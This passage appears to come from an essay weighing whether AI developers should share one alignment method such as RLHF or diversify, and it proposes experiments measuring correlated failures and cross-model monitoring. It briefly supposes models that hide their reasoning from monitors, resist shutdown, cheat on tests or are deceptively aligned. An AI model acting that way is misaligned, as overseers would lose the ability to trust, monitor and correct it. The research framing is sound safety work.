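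Pretraining with human feedback has the best evidence of making a practical difference, because Maini and colleagues' warning tags helped the effects of safety training persist through harmless fine-tuning. Developers would normally add this method to RLHF as extra protection rather than use it as a replacement. It might not help much if later training rewarded bad behaviour.

Process supervision can catch bad reasoning behind a correct answer. But if it taught a model to hide its reasoning, it would weaken both the training and the monitors that read that reasoning, making the two safeguards more likely to fail together.

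Methods designed to work differently may still fail in the same ways. Goel and colleagues give the example of unlearning, which tries to remove dangerous knowledge from a model. Researchers proposed it as a complement to training models to refuse, but a later study found that the two had similar effects in practice.

### The case for sharing one method

A shared method attracts more scrutiny. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that sharing lets machine-learning researchers reuse one another's work and spreads each improvement widely. Researchers have spent years documenting RLHF's faults, such as its bias towards long answers, and a developer can apply a published fix without repeating the research. If this attention cut the shared method's failure rate from 10% to 5%, the chance that all five developers fail would drop to 5%, and so would the chance that at least one fails.

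If the developers instead chose five unrelated methods that each failed 20% of the time, all five would fail at once only 0.03% of the time, but at least one would fail 67% of the time. Anyone who thinks a single failure could be catastrophic should strongly prefer the shared method in this example. Encouraging variety for its own sake could also lead companies to use weaker safeguards. In the AlpacaFarm tests, for example, training on preference labels produced a worse assistant than RLHF did.

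Shared flaws are also easier to anticipate, because when one developer finds a fault, others with similar systems know where to look. But the online discussion *Homogeneity vs. heterogeneity in AI takeoff scenarios* argues that if developers build advanced AIs in similar ways, whether the first one is aligned will largely predict whether later ones are. An early failure would be a useful warning only if people noticed it, survived it and had time to change course.

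Adding a method to RLHF avoids much of this conflict. Suppose a developer adds a safeguard that independently stops half of the failures that get past RLHF. The developer's risk falls from 10% to 5%, and no other developer's risk rises. This works only if the new safeguard doesn't weaken RLHF and the two fail independently. Google's conditional pretraining and Anthropic's documents about its principles both fit this approach.

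Developers can also keep another training method in reserve, which Dung and Mai argue would be valuable if, say, models began to resist being shut down. Neglect has probably done the most harm here, because published tests of debate and of pretraining with human feedback remain so limited that anyone who needed either method in a hurry would first have to solve basic engineering problems. The harm is limited, though, because the ideas are public and a company with enough computing power could start work on them at any time.

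### An experiment to measure the benefit

Researchers could measure the value of variety by training copies of one base model with RLHF, control tokens, SteerLM, debate or process supervision, then testing whether the copies fail on the same inputs. All the copies would start from the same supervised fine-tuning and, as far as possible, learn from human judgements of the same responses. Each method would need several runs, because even two RLHF models differ by chance.

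The tests should include false answers, harmful requests and chances to cheat, with many attempts at each to reduce the effect of luck. Researchers would then compare pairs of models trained by different methods with pairs trained by the same method. Both kinds of pair should get the same questions, to control for difficulty. Researchers should also match models by overall failure rate, or a weak method could look usefully different just because it fails more often.

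Chang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.984 between copies of one pretrained model when only the order of the post-training examples changed, which gives a baseline for judging a change of method. If changing the method lowered the correlation to 0.97, the method would hardly matter for variety. A drop to about 0.8 would mean the change affected variety as much as pretraining the model again.

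Pretraining with human feedback needs a slightly different test, because it can't start from a finished base model. Researchers would have to pretrain several models with labels and several without, then give them all the same post-training. The right baseline would be closer to 0.811, the correlation between separate runs on the same data. The compute required rises quickly with model size. Chang and colleagues cite a project that pretrained ten 7-billion-parameter models, each taking about 15,000 hours on an A100, an older Nvidia chip.

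A second test could measure containment by having each model monitor the others' work and counting the failures it missed. If an RLHF-trained monitor missed 10% of failures by another RLHF model but only 4% of those by a debate-trained model, that would suggest a benefit from variety, provided the two sets of failures were equally easy to spot. A monitor trained by a third method could check whether they were. Small models would be enough to test ordinary mistakes, but deceptive alignment may appear only in models capable of planning around their training.
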